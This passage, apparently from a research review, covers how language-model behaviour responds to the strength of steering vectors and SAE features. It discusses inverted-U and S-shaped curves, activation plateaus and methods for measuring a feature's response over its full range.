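Text from "surgical" models stayed coherent while its emotion changed. "Repetitive" models produced phrases such as "contentment contentment", and "explosive" models produced incoherent text. The ratio identifies the explosive models but can't separate the other two groups, because repeated words are as easy to predict as good prose. The base version of Gemma 2 2B has a lower ratio than the repetitive Gemma 3 model, and only reading their outputs could justify putting them in different groups.

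Qwen2.5 shows the clearest regime shift, a change in the kind of effect and not only in its size. At strengths of 0.03 and above, the model began to produce Chinese words in response to English prompts. These words were related to the emotion without naming it, such as a word for "invade" under steering towards hostility. Results at strengths up to 0.02 gave no reason to expect this.

Jeong describes the dose-response relationship as monotonic, meaning it never reverses, while Bas and Novak found a reversal for most traits. The two results may be compatible. Jeong measured both the emotion of the text and how far the internal activations moved along the emotion vector, and activations can keep moving after the text stops making sense. GPT-2 also stayed coherent up to the highest strength tested, so the tests may have stopped before any decline began.

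#### Recovering from a push off topic

McKenzie and colleagues measured an unintended effect of steering, in which the model corrects itself partway through a response. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain tasks such as calculating a probability while steering it with an unrelated SAE feature. With a feature for body positions, the model began its explanation of probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, with a better answer. The steering remained on throughout, and the second answer still contained a stray reference to optics.

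In their main experiment, the researchers chose a separate steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. The model explicitly started again in 7.4% of responses, and 3.8% of all responses improved as a result. Without steering, it never did so in 7,892 trials.

The researchers then tested ten strengths around the average of those calibrated values. Restarts were most common slightly below the average and became rarer as steering grew weaker or stronger. This makes sense, because weak steering leaves the answer on topic, with nothing to correct, while strong steering makes the model repeat itself, so it can't write the correction. Another experiment supports the idea that steering interferes with correction. When an unsteered model received an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself more often than a steered model did, and about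 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

The exact height and position of the peak are uncertain because the counts are small. The highest restart rate was 2.7% of about 226 responses, or roughly six, and the rate of successful correction peaked at 1.0%, or about two. McKenzie and colleagues also applied the same strength to every feature in this test, which was too strong for some and too weak for others, so the curve for a typical single feature is probably taller and narrower than the average.

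#### When the measure creates the steps

Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. As steering grew stronger, the model replaced introverted choices with extraverted ones in steps, at unevenly spaced steering strengths. The change had to come in steps because the number of extraverted choices can only be a whole number from zero to five.

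The same vectors had limited influence on open-ended text, and extra context in the prompt could easily override them. The responses became gibberish beyond a strength of 0.4 in either direction. The same intervention could therefore appear to have a large effect on a questionnaire but a small one in conversation over the same range of strengths.

We also can't compare steering strengths directly across these studies. Bas and Novak multiply the vector as computed by 1 to 20, while Jeong adds a vector at every layer whose length is 0.05 times that of the model's activation vector. Even within one study, the same coefficient can have different effects at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) applied the same set of coefficients to SAE features at several layers, and at one late layer of a model with 2 billion parameters the outputs lost coherence. The paper attributes this to the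 layer's larger activations, about 188 compared with 75 two layers earlier, which made the push from each coefficient about 2.5 times as large. This may not fully explain the result, since a push that grows in proportion to the activations remains the same fraction of them. The layer's closeness to the output may also matter.

### Why the curves have these shapes

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically what should happen as steering grows stronger. They studied steering vectors in a model simple enough for exact proofs. It rests on four assumptions:

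- Each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts.
- Each context, meaning the text so far, contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other context, and nothing else about the context matters.
- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

For each context $j$, the model stores a vector $\mathbf{h}_j$ and multiplies it by a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ to get the logits. Steering changes the logits to $\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{h}_j+\alpha\mathbf{v})$. There are no layers between the steering and the output.

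#### Why most concept tokens gain and then lose

The analysis depends on one number per token, its log-odds:

$$M(z)=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\in P}\log p(z\mid c_i)-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\in N}\log p(z\mid c_i)$$

Here $P$ and $N$ are the $q$ contexts with the concept and the $q$ contexts without it that went into the steering vector. $M(z)$ is high if token $z$ is much more likely when the concept is present. Because the model has learned the probabilities perfectly, adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ raises the logit of $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. The steered probability is therefore

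$$p_\alpha(z)=\frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z)=M(z)-\bar M(\alpha)$$

where $\bar M(\alpha)$ is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability only while its log-odds are above this average. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high log-odds, so the average keeps rising. Sooner or later it overtakes most concept tokens, and they begin to lose.

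For example, suppose a vector for joy acts on three possible next words. "Ecstatic" has log-odds of 3, "happy" has 2 and "table" has 0.

| Steering strength | "Ecstatic" | "Happy" | "Table" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 49% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 100% |

As steering grows stronger, the probability of "happy" rises from 9% to about 50% and then falls to 6%, although steering favours it over "table" at every strength. It falls because "ecstatic", which has the highest log-odds, keeps gaining probability. At very large strengths, nearly all the probability goes to the token or tokens with the highest log-odds. This is how the theory explains repetitive text, since a model that gives one word 94% of the probability will write that word almost every time.

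Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the total probability of the target concept (last column) always increases with steering strength, along an S-shaped curve. This agrees with the rising half of Bas and Novak's inverted U but seems to conflict with the falling half. The two results can be reconciled if the judge scores more than vocabulary, since a response that only repeats the word "ecstatic" contains plenty of joy tokens but doesn't read like a joyful person's answer.

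#### Why a little steering costs so little

The theory also predicts how steering affects the model's average loss. For small $\alpha$, the increase is

$$\Delta L(\alpha)\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is how often context $j$ occurs and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of the log-odds across the next tokens in that context. The curve is U-shaped because the unsteered model already makes the best possible predictions. A push in either direction can only make them worse, so the minimum is at zero, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum.

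Weak steering can produce some of the intended effect while barely raising the loss. In the example, a strength of 0.1 raises the joy words from 10% to 12% and the loss by about 0.002. A strength of 1 raises them to 49% and the loss by about 0.36, so each percentage point gained adds about nine times as much loss. Any smooth system that starts at its best loss would have a range where steering adds little loss, and Anthropic's sweet spot may be the bottom of such a U-shaped curve.

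Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms performance. That is true of the average loss in their model, but steering could still improve performance on a particular task. Real models also haven't learned their training data perfectly, so their loss may be lowest at a steering strength slightly above or below zero.

#### Why the effect has a limit

The simple model lets the logits grow without limit. Real transformers prevent this through normalisation, which rescales the internal vector to a standard size before each block of computation and before the final logits. If LN is this rescaling, the steered logits are

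$$\mathbf{y}(\alpha)=\mathrm{LN}\left(\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}+R(\alpha)\right)\mathbf{W}^\top$$

where $R(\alpha)$ collects the changes that steering causes in later blocks. Each of those blocks receives a rescaled input, so $R(\alpha)$ can't grow without limit. When $\alpha$ is very large, $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ swamps the other terms, and the logits approach $\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{v})\mathbf{W}^\top$. The prompt no longer appears in that expression, so the model gives the same predictions whatever the user asked.

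Suppose that $\mathbf{h}$ has length 100, that $\mathbf{v}$ has length 10 and is at right angles to it, and that we ignore $R$. At $\alpha=10$, the combined vector is 45° from the steering direction. At $\alpha=100$ it is about 6° away, and at $\alpha=1{,}000$ about half a degree. Rescaling removes any difference in length, so the last tenfold increase changes almost nothing.

#### What the experiments confirmed

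Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts, such as joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They made each vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that didn't. At each strength, they generated 32 responses to each of 12 prompts and used another language model to judge whether each response expressed the concept. They measured loss on a million tokens of web text.

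Most of the predicted shapes appeared:

- Most of the tokens they plotted gained and then lost probability, while a few dominated at large strengths. For joy, the likeliest tokens at a strength of 200 included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".
- The share of responses with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve.
- Loss was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large strengths, as normalisation implies.

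The token result is partly due to selection, because the plotted tokens were the eight most probable at a steering strength of 200. But selection doesn't explain why so many of them were even more probable at some lower strength.

Two results didn't match the theory. For some concepts and layers, the S-shaped curve broke down over a range of strengths because a punctuation mark became the most probable token and the output degenerated. Also, the tokens that dominated at the last layer tended to be those with the most extreme log-odds, as the theory predicts, but in the middle layers they generally weren't. The later layers, which the theory leaves out, evidently change the effect of steering.

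Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove their results for steering vectors and leave SAE features to future work. The formula for $p_\alpha(z)$ should also apply to any direction that changes the logits linearly, if $M(z)$ is replaced with the direction's effect on each logit. The change is nearly linear in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, but this is much less certain for directions in the middle layers of a large model.

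### Plateaus and boundaries

Experiments that disturb a model's early activations have found that its output can respond nonlinearly. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the internal vector at the last token of a short text, near the beginning of GPT-2, and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. The model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the vector by about two thirds of its own length ($2\sin 20^\circ\approx 0.68$). When they started from random vectors with realistic statistics, the output changed immediately.

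They call the flat region an activation plateau and explain it as error correction. Features in superposition interfere weakly with one another, so a model might learn to ignore small activations. A random rotation changes many features slightly, and none would pass the level at which later layers respond.

Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that other explanations are possible. A model may behave oddly when it starts from a vector that no text produces, which would explain the contrast with random vectors without any error correction. They also used KL divergence as one measure of the output. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' smooth model, KL divergence grows with the square of the steering strength, so it would look flat near zero even without a plateau.

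Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used a measure without this drawback. They took two prompts that differed in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". They moved the model's state after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's in 50 small, equal steps and recorded how far the final internal vector had moved after each one. If the model responded linearly, equal steps would produce equal changes in that vector.

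For prompts with different meanings, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that the model's states fall into large stable regions that correspond to differences in meaning, and that similar prompts usually share a region. The difference between the logits of the two expected next words jumped in the same way, so the jump can't come from converting logits into probabilities.

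They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so the plateaus must come from something models learn. Other model families except Gemma gave similar results.

#### Do features have their own thresholds?

Neither experiment moved a model along a single feature, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) did in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They steered an early layer of six models with vectors for concepts such as wealth and gender, and in one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, they also tested directions from an SAE. For each direction, they measured the angle at which the output had changed by a set amount.

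If models correct errors feature by feature, a push along one feature should leave the plateau sooner than an equally large push split between two. The researchers summarised this in an exponent $p$. When two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to go further than either one alone by a factor of

$$2^{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{p}}$$

in terms of the sine of the angle. With $p=2$ the factor is 1, which means that no direction is special. Random directions gave values of about 2, steering vectors about 2.3, and SAE directions something in between.

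The difference was consistent across the six models but small. With $p=2.3$, the mixture has to go only about 5% further to reach the set amount of change. That amount was also half of the largest change seen, so every rising curve reaches it at some angle, whether or not the curve has a sharp edge. The results are good evidence that feature directions have a special status in these models, but weaker evidence that each feature has its own threshold.

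*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* built artificial internal states out of SAE features and found that they lacked the plateaus around real states, where small changes barely affect the model's output. Small changes to an SAE's reconstruction may therefore affect the output more than the same changes to the state it imitates. Templeton and colleagues' clamping method reduces this risk by adding the reconstruction error back.

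#### Can both accounts be right?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory assumes that logits change linearly with steering strength. Plateaus contradict that assumption, but they are consistent with most of the shapes the theory predicts. An effect that is flat, then steep, then flat again is also S-shaped, and a steep boundary can still be smooth at a fine enough scale.

The accounts may apply to different depths. The theory describes steering immediately before a model's output, whereas the plateau experiments disturbed the first layers. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the disturbance and the measurement. When Janiak and colleagues moved their intervention from the first layer to the seventh in one model, the curve became smoother but still had a clear jump. Steering is usually applied in a middle layer, so its effects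 should fall somewhere between the two accounts.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured smooth curves for whole responses, but each point averages 12 prompts, so the curves can't show whether behaviour on a single prompt changes gradually or abruptly. If every prompt had a sharp boundary at a slightly different strength, the average would still rise gradually.

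## How can a feature's response be measured over its whole range?

To measure an SAE feature over its whole range, a researcher has to estimate both its input-side curve and its output-side curve. Most studies have measured only one, but their methods can be combined into a single procedure. The results need careful interpretation because a gradual effect can look like a sudden switch, and averaging over prompts can hide a real switch.

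### Sampling texts at every level

The input side requires varied text, a label to test and a judge who doesn't know how strongly each text activated the feature.

1. Run the model on the text and record the feature's activation at every token. Count the tokens on which it is off as well.
2. Divide the nonzero activations into ten intervals with equal numbers of firings, then divide them again into ten intervals of equal width.
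3. Draw 20 texts at random from each interval, and note how many firings the interval contains.
4. Add 100 random texts on which the feature is off.
5. Shuffle the texts and have the judge decide whether the label fits each one.
6. Report the share of fitting texts in every interval, next to the number of firings.

Whether a feature fires can depend on the text used. When Paulo and colleagues switched to a dataset closer to the data their larger Gemma SAE was trained on, the share of its features that never fired fell from 15% to 1%.

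Activations can be divided into intervals with equal counts or equal widths, but both methods have drawbacks. Suppose a feature's activations follow an exponential distribution, with a maximum ten times the mean, and are divided into ten intervals. With equal counts, the weakest tenth of firings covers 1% of the distance from zero to the maximum and the strongest tenth covers 77%, so fairly strong and extreme activations end up in the same interval. With equal widths, the extreme activations get their own interval, but it contains only about 6 of 50,000 firings. Oikarinen and Weng used eight equally wide intervals to find the neuron that responds to both skiing and dog-like animals, and they note that the upper intervals contain far fewer images.

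The counts are also necessary for calculating an overall figure. If interval $b$ contains $n_b$ firings and the label fits a share $s_b$ of them, the feature's specificity is

$$\frac{\sum_b n_b s_b}{\sum_b n_b}$$

In the earlier worked example, the plain average of concept A's shares at the three levels is 53%, but weighting them by the number of firings gives the correct figure of 19%.

Twenty texts per activation interval are enough to detect a large decline in how often the label fits, but not a small one. If the label fits 10 of 20 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 30% to 70%. If it fits 50 of 100, the confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

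Texts on which the feature is off can expose a label that is far too broad, but they give a poor estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the 10,000 tokens on which the feature fired in the worked example came from a dataset of 10 million. If concept A were present on 1% of the other tokens, it would occur there about 100,000 times, and the feature's sensitivity would be about 2%. Yet a random sample of 100 of those other tokens would have a 37% chance of including no case of A. To measure sensitivity, researchers have to start from texts that contain the concept.

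### What quantile sampling does to a label

The same intervals can supply the examples for writing a label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels improved when the examples came from the whole activation range, and they also checked where the improvement occurred. For more than 500 SAE features, they compared labels written from the strongest examples, from a random sample of all activations, and from equal numbers of examples from each tenth of the distribution. They tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth, and on 100 that didn't.

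Labels based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out texts where the feature was off, but they missed more of the texts where it was on. All three kinds of label did worse at weaker activations, and those based on the strongest examples got worse by the most.

Random and quantile sampling gave very similar scores, as expected, because a random sample of 40 firings contains four from each tenth on average, and a quantile sample contains exactly four. Quantile sampling mainly prevents samples that over-represent some tenths by chance.

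Paulo and colleagues found that both methods can produce labels too broad to be meaningful. La Rosa and colleagues avoid this by labeling each activation range separately, but the reader then has to make sense of five labels per neuron.

### A neuron as a weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron in an image network with a short formula. Their method, Linear Explanations, predicts the activation on image $x$ as

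$$s(x)=b+\sum_j w_j\,P(c_j\mid x)$$

where $P(c_j\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_j$ is present, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. One neuron's formula is 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47. The predicted activation is therefore about 2.9 for a clear picture of a lobster, 1.8 for a flute and 0.5 for a picture of neither. CLIP-Dissect, a method that works from a neuron's 100 strongest images, labelled the same neuron "lobster".

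The fitting has four steps:

1. Make a table of how likely each concept is to be present in each image. One version uses the dataset's own class labels. Another uses SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image, with about 8,400 candidate concepts.
2. Set aside 70% of the images for fitting, 10% for choosing between formulas and 20% for the final test.
3. Find a weight for every concept that minimises the squared error over all the fitting images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
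4. Build a short formula from the concepts with the largest weights. Try ten candidates at a time, keep the one that improves the prediction most, and stop when no candidate raises the correlation by more than 0.02 or the formula has ten concepts. Then refit the weights without the penalty.

For neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the SigLIP version produced formulas with 4.7 concepts on average. Oikarinen and Weng tested the formulas on 10,000 new images, using a second SigLIP model to judge which concepts each image contained.

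| Method | Correlation with the neuron's activations | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |
| Linear Explanations, class labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |

The ablation score measures how well the predicted activations can replace the real ones inside the network. A score of 1 means the replacement leaves the loss on every image unchanged, and a score of 0 means it does no better than replacing every activation with the neuron's average. The best method scored 0.073, so using its predictions changed the loss only about 7% less than using the average did. A correlation of 0.38 is also modest, accounting for about 14% of the variance.

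Part of the advantage could come from using several concepts where the other methods use one label. But in ViT-B/16, another image network, the SigLIP formulas averaged only 1.8 concepts and still had twice CLIP-Dissect's correlation (0.35 against 0.17). Another part comes from using related models to write and test the formulas. With a judge from a different model family, the ResNet-50 correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.30, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17.

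A formula can record that a neuron responds to two concepts at different levels, which a yes-or-no label can't. But it gives each concept only one weight, so it can't distinguish a concept that always adds 2 from one that adds 4 half the time. It can also include only concepts from a list of candidates, while a language model can write a description that isn't limited to a list.

Oikarinen and Weng expect the method to work on SAE features without changes, but two practical problems are likely. SAE features are exactly zero on most tokens, while a weighted sum of concepts rarely is. Judging thousands of concepts on every token of a large text collection would also take a lot of computation. Researchers could combine the two approaches by having a language model suggest a handful of concepts from quantile samples, marking those concepts in a few hundred texts, and then fitting the weights.

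### Turning the feature up step by step

To measure the output side, a researcher clamps the feature to a series of values and records what the model does at each one. If the values come from the feature's own activations, the resulting curve can be compared with the input side.

1. Before running anything, write down what effect the label predicts.
2. Choose 100 prompts on which the feature fires strongly, 100 on which it fires weakly and 100 on which it is off.
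3. Clamp the feature to zero, to the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 99th percentiles of its nonzero activations, and to its maximum.
4. Continue to 2, 5 and 10 times the maximum, and mark the point on the plot where natural values end.
5. At every level, record the logits of the relevant tokens, more than one behaviour, and the coherence of the text.
6. Repeat the series with five random directions, using pushes of the same size.

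The three groups of prompts need separate curves because clamping a feature to $c$ changes its activation by $c-f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which depends on the text. Suppose a feature's activation is 2 on one prompt and 8 on another. Clamping it to 5 adds 3 on the first and subtracts 3 on the second. If the effect is proportional to the change, the average effect is zero, even though the clamp altered both outputs.

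Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, followed a similar sequence with SAE features in GPT-2 small, starting with written predictions. The model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", and some features fired strongly for one name. On average, the model's logit for the correct name was 3.73 higher than for the wrong one, and ablating a feature reduced the preference for its name by 0.7. When Munigety ablated 15 such features together, the model still chose the correct name on 98% of prompts. On new kinds of prompt, the features' effects weakened substantially, even where they fired as before. A response curve measured on one kind of prompt may therefore not hold for another, even if the feature fires similarly on both.

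#### Logits, behaviour and coherence

Logits show effects too small to change any word. At small doses, a researcher can estimate these effects from the gradient. Guo and colleagues found that this estimate also predicted the sign of the effect at much larger doses. It was right in 753 of 756 cases when they moved an SAE feature by 2 standard deviations, and in 712 when they moved it by 10. But the sign doesn't determine the curve's shape, so researchers still need to test the larger doses.

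Measuring only one behaviour may miss a change in the kind of effect a feature has. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added different amounts of an SAE feature's direction to Gemma 2 2B's internal state. The feature's label was about AI self-disclaimers and comparisons with humans. At a coefficient of −200, the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, and the text stayed as varied as before. The share with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, which on its own would look like partial suppression.

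A detector that doesn't check for repeated phrases can make steered answers seem more coherent than they are. For a similar feature in the Qwen3-1.7B model, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen generated 96 answers at a coefficient of +500. A standard detector, which looks for very short answers and for immediately repeated words or characters, flagged none of them. But their vocabulary was less than half as varied as that of unsteered answers, and only 12 passed a stricter test for repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering.

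A graph can show where steering starts to degrade the text. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports how well an SAE-steered model asked seven kinds of question. Its plots connect points with a line only where a score for fluency and format is above 4.0, and leave the rest as separate markers. They show that the target behaviour kept increasing after the text had started to degrade.

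#### What to compare the effect with

Any large push disturbs a model, so a feature's effect has to be compared with that of random directions. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments on Qwen, random directions reduced vocabulary variety by about a third. The features differed in the kind of damage they caused. Suppressing three of them together left 7 of 72 answers full of placeholder codes, including a recipe that listed "Vc. 100+" after the tomatoes. Random directions that distorted the internal state by about the same amount did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers.

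Pushes of equal size can still differ in size relative to the model's internal vector. In Qwen, that vector had an average length of 1,577 on the tokens of the prompt but only about 840 on the tokens of the answer, so the same coefficient was almost twice as large in relative terms while the model was writing. Paulo and colleagues instead match interventions by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities, because a strong enough push can make the output easy to describe just by making the model repeat itself.

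The comparison also has to exclude the SAE's reconstruction error. Researchers can add the error back, as Templeton and colleagues did, or use the reconstruction as the baseline, as Hoang and colleagues did. They can check either setup by clamping the feature to its existing value on each token. If the output differs from the baseline, the code is measuring something other than the feature.

A flat curve needs a check too, because the direction may be meaningless. *Same recipe, different curves*, a blog post by bamdad, describes a steering vector for formality that had almost no effect on Mistral-7B. This doesn't show that the model resists such steering, because vectors computed from different subsets of the examples sometimes pointed in nearly opposite directions, with cosine similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. A sentiment vector made the same way for the same model was stable and worked.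 For an SAE feature, the corresponding check is whether an SAE trained from another random starting point has a matching feature.

### Half-maximal dose, slope and ceiling

Pharmacologists often summarise a dose-response curve by fitting an S-shaped function. For a steering strength $c$, one common form is

$$E(c)=E_0+\frac{E_{\max}-E_0}{1+e^{-k(c-c_{50})}}$$

The curve has four fitted quantities. $E_0$ is the floor at low doses, and $E_{\max}$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. The half-maximal dose $c_{50}$ is the strength at which the effect is halfway between them. The slope $k$ determines how quickly the effect rises, with the rise from 10% to 90% of the way up spanning about $4.4/k$ on the dose axis.

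The half-maximal dose measures potency, or how small a dose can produce an effect, while the ceiling measures efficacy, or how large the effect can get. Suppose two features both have a floor of zero and a slope of 1. Feature A has a half-maximal dose of 2 and a ceiling of 30%, and feature B has a half-maximal dose of 8 and a ceiling of 90%. At a strength of 4, A produces the behaviour in 26% of answers and B in 2%. At a strength of 12, A produces it in 30% and B in 88%. A comparison at only one strength could therefore make either feature look stronger.

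Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found this problem in real comparisons between ordinary chat and settings where a model works as an agent with tools, using steering vectors rather than SAE features. For Llama 3.1 8B, the half-maximal dose was somewhat higher in the agent setting (5.9) than in chat (4.8). But the effect on the agent ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 times the effect in chat, depending on the dose. A researcher who tested only one dose could have concluded that steering hardly worked on the agent or that it worked slightly better than in chat.

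The reliability of the fitted values depends on the choice of doses. Pinto requires at least five doses that cover at least a fourfold range and include the half-maximal dose. Only one of 25 earlier pairs of curves from the same line of work met this standard. Reliability also depends on the formula, since fitting other S-shaped functions to the same data changed the size of the estimated shift in the half-maximal dose by a factor of up to three, but rarely its direction.

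A fit can also fail when the model's output becomes incoherent. For one steering vector on OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30, then fell to about zero at 43, where the output was no longer coherent. The program fitted the fall instead of the rise and put the half-maximal dose at 37. This suggested that the agent needed a dose 20 units higher than in chat, whereas the points where the measured curves crossed 0.5 suggested a dose about 4 units lower. Pinto excluded this case. An S-shaped function cannot represent the inverted U that Bas and Novak found for most traits, so researchers should fit it only to the coherent part of the curve and report where that part ends.

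### A switch that comes from the scale

A steady effect can look like a threshold when it is measured as a probability, because a model's probabilities are computed from its logits, and equal changes in a logit don't produce equal changes in a probability. For example, the log-odds of a behaviour, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, could rise in a straight line with steering strength $c$, as $-4+8c$, while the probability $P$ appears to have a threshold.

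| Steering strength $c$ | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 |

Each step, including those on either side of 0.5, adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The probability still changes slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because it can't go below 0 or above 1. A researcher who looked only at the last column might report a threshold between 0.25 and 0.75.

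Plotting the log-odds as well as the probability helps distinguish a steady effect from a real threshold, much as Janiak and colleagues' check of the logits did for their plateaus. A straight line means that each equal increase in the push changed the log-odds by the same amount, while a line that is flat and then turns upwards suggests a real threshold. Users are affected by the probability, so if the behaviour is dangerous, a rise from 12% to 88% is important whatever the log-odds do. But it is a mistake to infer from the probability curve that something inside the model switched on.

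#### Near-perfect fits

Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied how seven language models represent time horizons, meaning how far into the future a text looks. They steered each model from a short horizon towards a long one, raising the steering coefficient from 0 to 1 in ten steps. They computed the steering directions from contrasting prompts, so the results concern steering vectors and not SAE features. To measure the effect, they ran the rest of the model and applied a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the final layer to estimate the probability that the horizon was long.

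Gupta and Shenk then fitted a logistic curve for every layer of every model, once for prompts that state the horizon ("in five years") and once for prompts that only imply it. The 468 fits had a median $R^2$ of 0.99999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They conclude that the S-shaped curve is the correct form, and that late layers act almost like a switch while early layers respond more gradually.

A steady steering effect would produce this close fit to a logistic curve. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the final layer's values and converts it into a probability with the logistic function. If that sum changes linearly with steering strength, the probability follows a logistic curve and $R^2$ is 1. The layers between the steering and the probe aren't linear, so a close fit wasn't guaranteed. It suggests that the weighted sum responded almost linearly to steering, at least where the probability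 was changing, which is evidence against a threshold.

On the log-odds scale, each of these logistic curves is a straight line with slope $k$, so $k$ is the change in log-odds as the coefficient goes from 0 to 1. For prompts that state the horizon, the median $k$ was 10.7 in the first quarter of the layers and 34.1 in the last. Steering in late layers therefore moved the probe about three times as far on this scale.

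$R^2$ is also a poor measure of fit at the ends of the curve. Log-odds of −6 and −9 differ greatly, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.002 and 0.0001, look the same on the plot, and the difference hardly affects the fit. A threshold at very weak steering could therefore go unnoticed. The probe measures only the model's internal state, so the results don't show that the model's answers changed in the same way. Gupta and Shenk acknowledge that the model's behaviour still needs testing.

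A logistic curve can fit the data well without having a meaningful midpoint. Gupta and Shenk fitted logistic curves, without steering, to the growth of the gap between short and long horizons from one layer to the next. For Gemma 2 2B, $R^2$ was 0.93, but the curve reached its midpoint at layer 99 of a model with 26 layers. The data covered only the lower part of the S-shaped curve, so the rest was extrapolated. Gupta and Shenk treat such midpoints as extrapolations, and the same caution applies to any half-maximal dose beyond the strongest dose tested.

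### A switch that disappears in the average

Averaging over prompts can create the opposite error by making abrupt changes look gradual, as it may have done in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' smooth curves. Suppose ten prompts each switch from never producing a behaviour to always producing it, the first at a strength of 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 10. The average rises by 10 percentage points at each step, so the plotted points lie on a straight line.

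Pharmacologists distinguish graded responses from quantal ones. A graded response varies in size within one individual, as when a drug lowers a patient's blood pressure more at higher doses. A quantal response either happens or doesn't, as when a patient falls asleep. A quantal curve shows the share of a population that has responded at each dose, and its half-maximal dose is the one at which half of those who will respond have done so. Its slope shows how much thresholds vary between individuals, not how abruptly any of them responds.

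Pinto's curves are quantal, meaning that each one pools yes-or-no results from about 200 test items at each dose. A curve is steep if the items switched at similar doses and shallow if they switched at different doses, even if every switch was sharp. The quality of the fit can't show whether individual items respond sharply or gradually, because sharp switches whose thresholds follow a logistic distribution produce exactly the same pooled curve as identical items that all respond gradually.

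To distinguish the two, researchers have to keep the results for each prompt. They could sample 20 answers to every prompt at the half-maximal dose. If the prompts switch sharply, most will show the behaviour in nearly all of their 20 answers or in almost none. If they respond gradually and in the same way, most will show it in about 8 to 12. The answers have to be sampled randomly because always choosing the most probable token can create false switches, as it may have done in Jeong's experiments.

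Another option is to shift each prompt's curve so that its half-maximal dose is at zero, then average the curves. A sharp switch stays sharp in this average. But noise can create a false switch, because aligning random fluctuations where they cross the halfway mark produces a step there. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the sampled answers to find each prompt's half-maximal dose and the other half to draw the curve.

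### What does a full measurement cost?

On the input side, one pass over the text records the activations of every feature in the SAE, so most of the expense per feature comes from judging the texts. Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection scoring with 100 texts per feature costs $588 for 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The procedure above needs up to 500 texts per feature, so at the same rate it would cost up to about 3 cents per feature, or $2,940 for 100,000.

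Measuring the output side takes much more computation, because every feature needs its own interventions. Testing 11 levels on 300 prompts takes 3,300 model runs. Five random directions add 16,500 and the unmodified model another 300, for 20,100 runs per feature. These runs measure only next-token logits. Sampling 20 answers to each of 30 prompts at every level would add 6,600 generated answers. This is manageable on a small model, and Munigety's experiments on GPT-2 small took about twenty minutes on an ordinary processor. For all 100,000 features of an SAE, the logit measurements alone would take about 2 billion runs.

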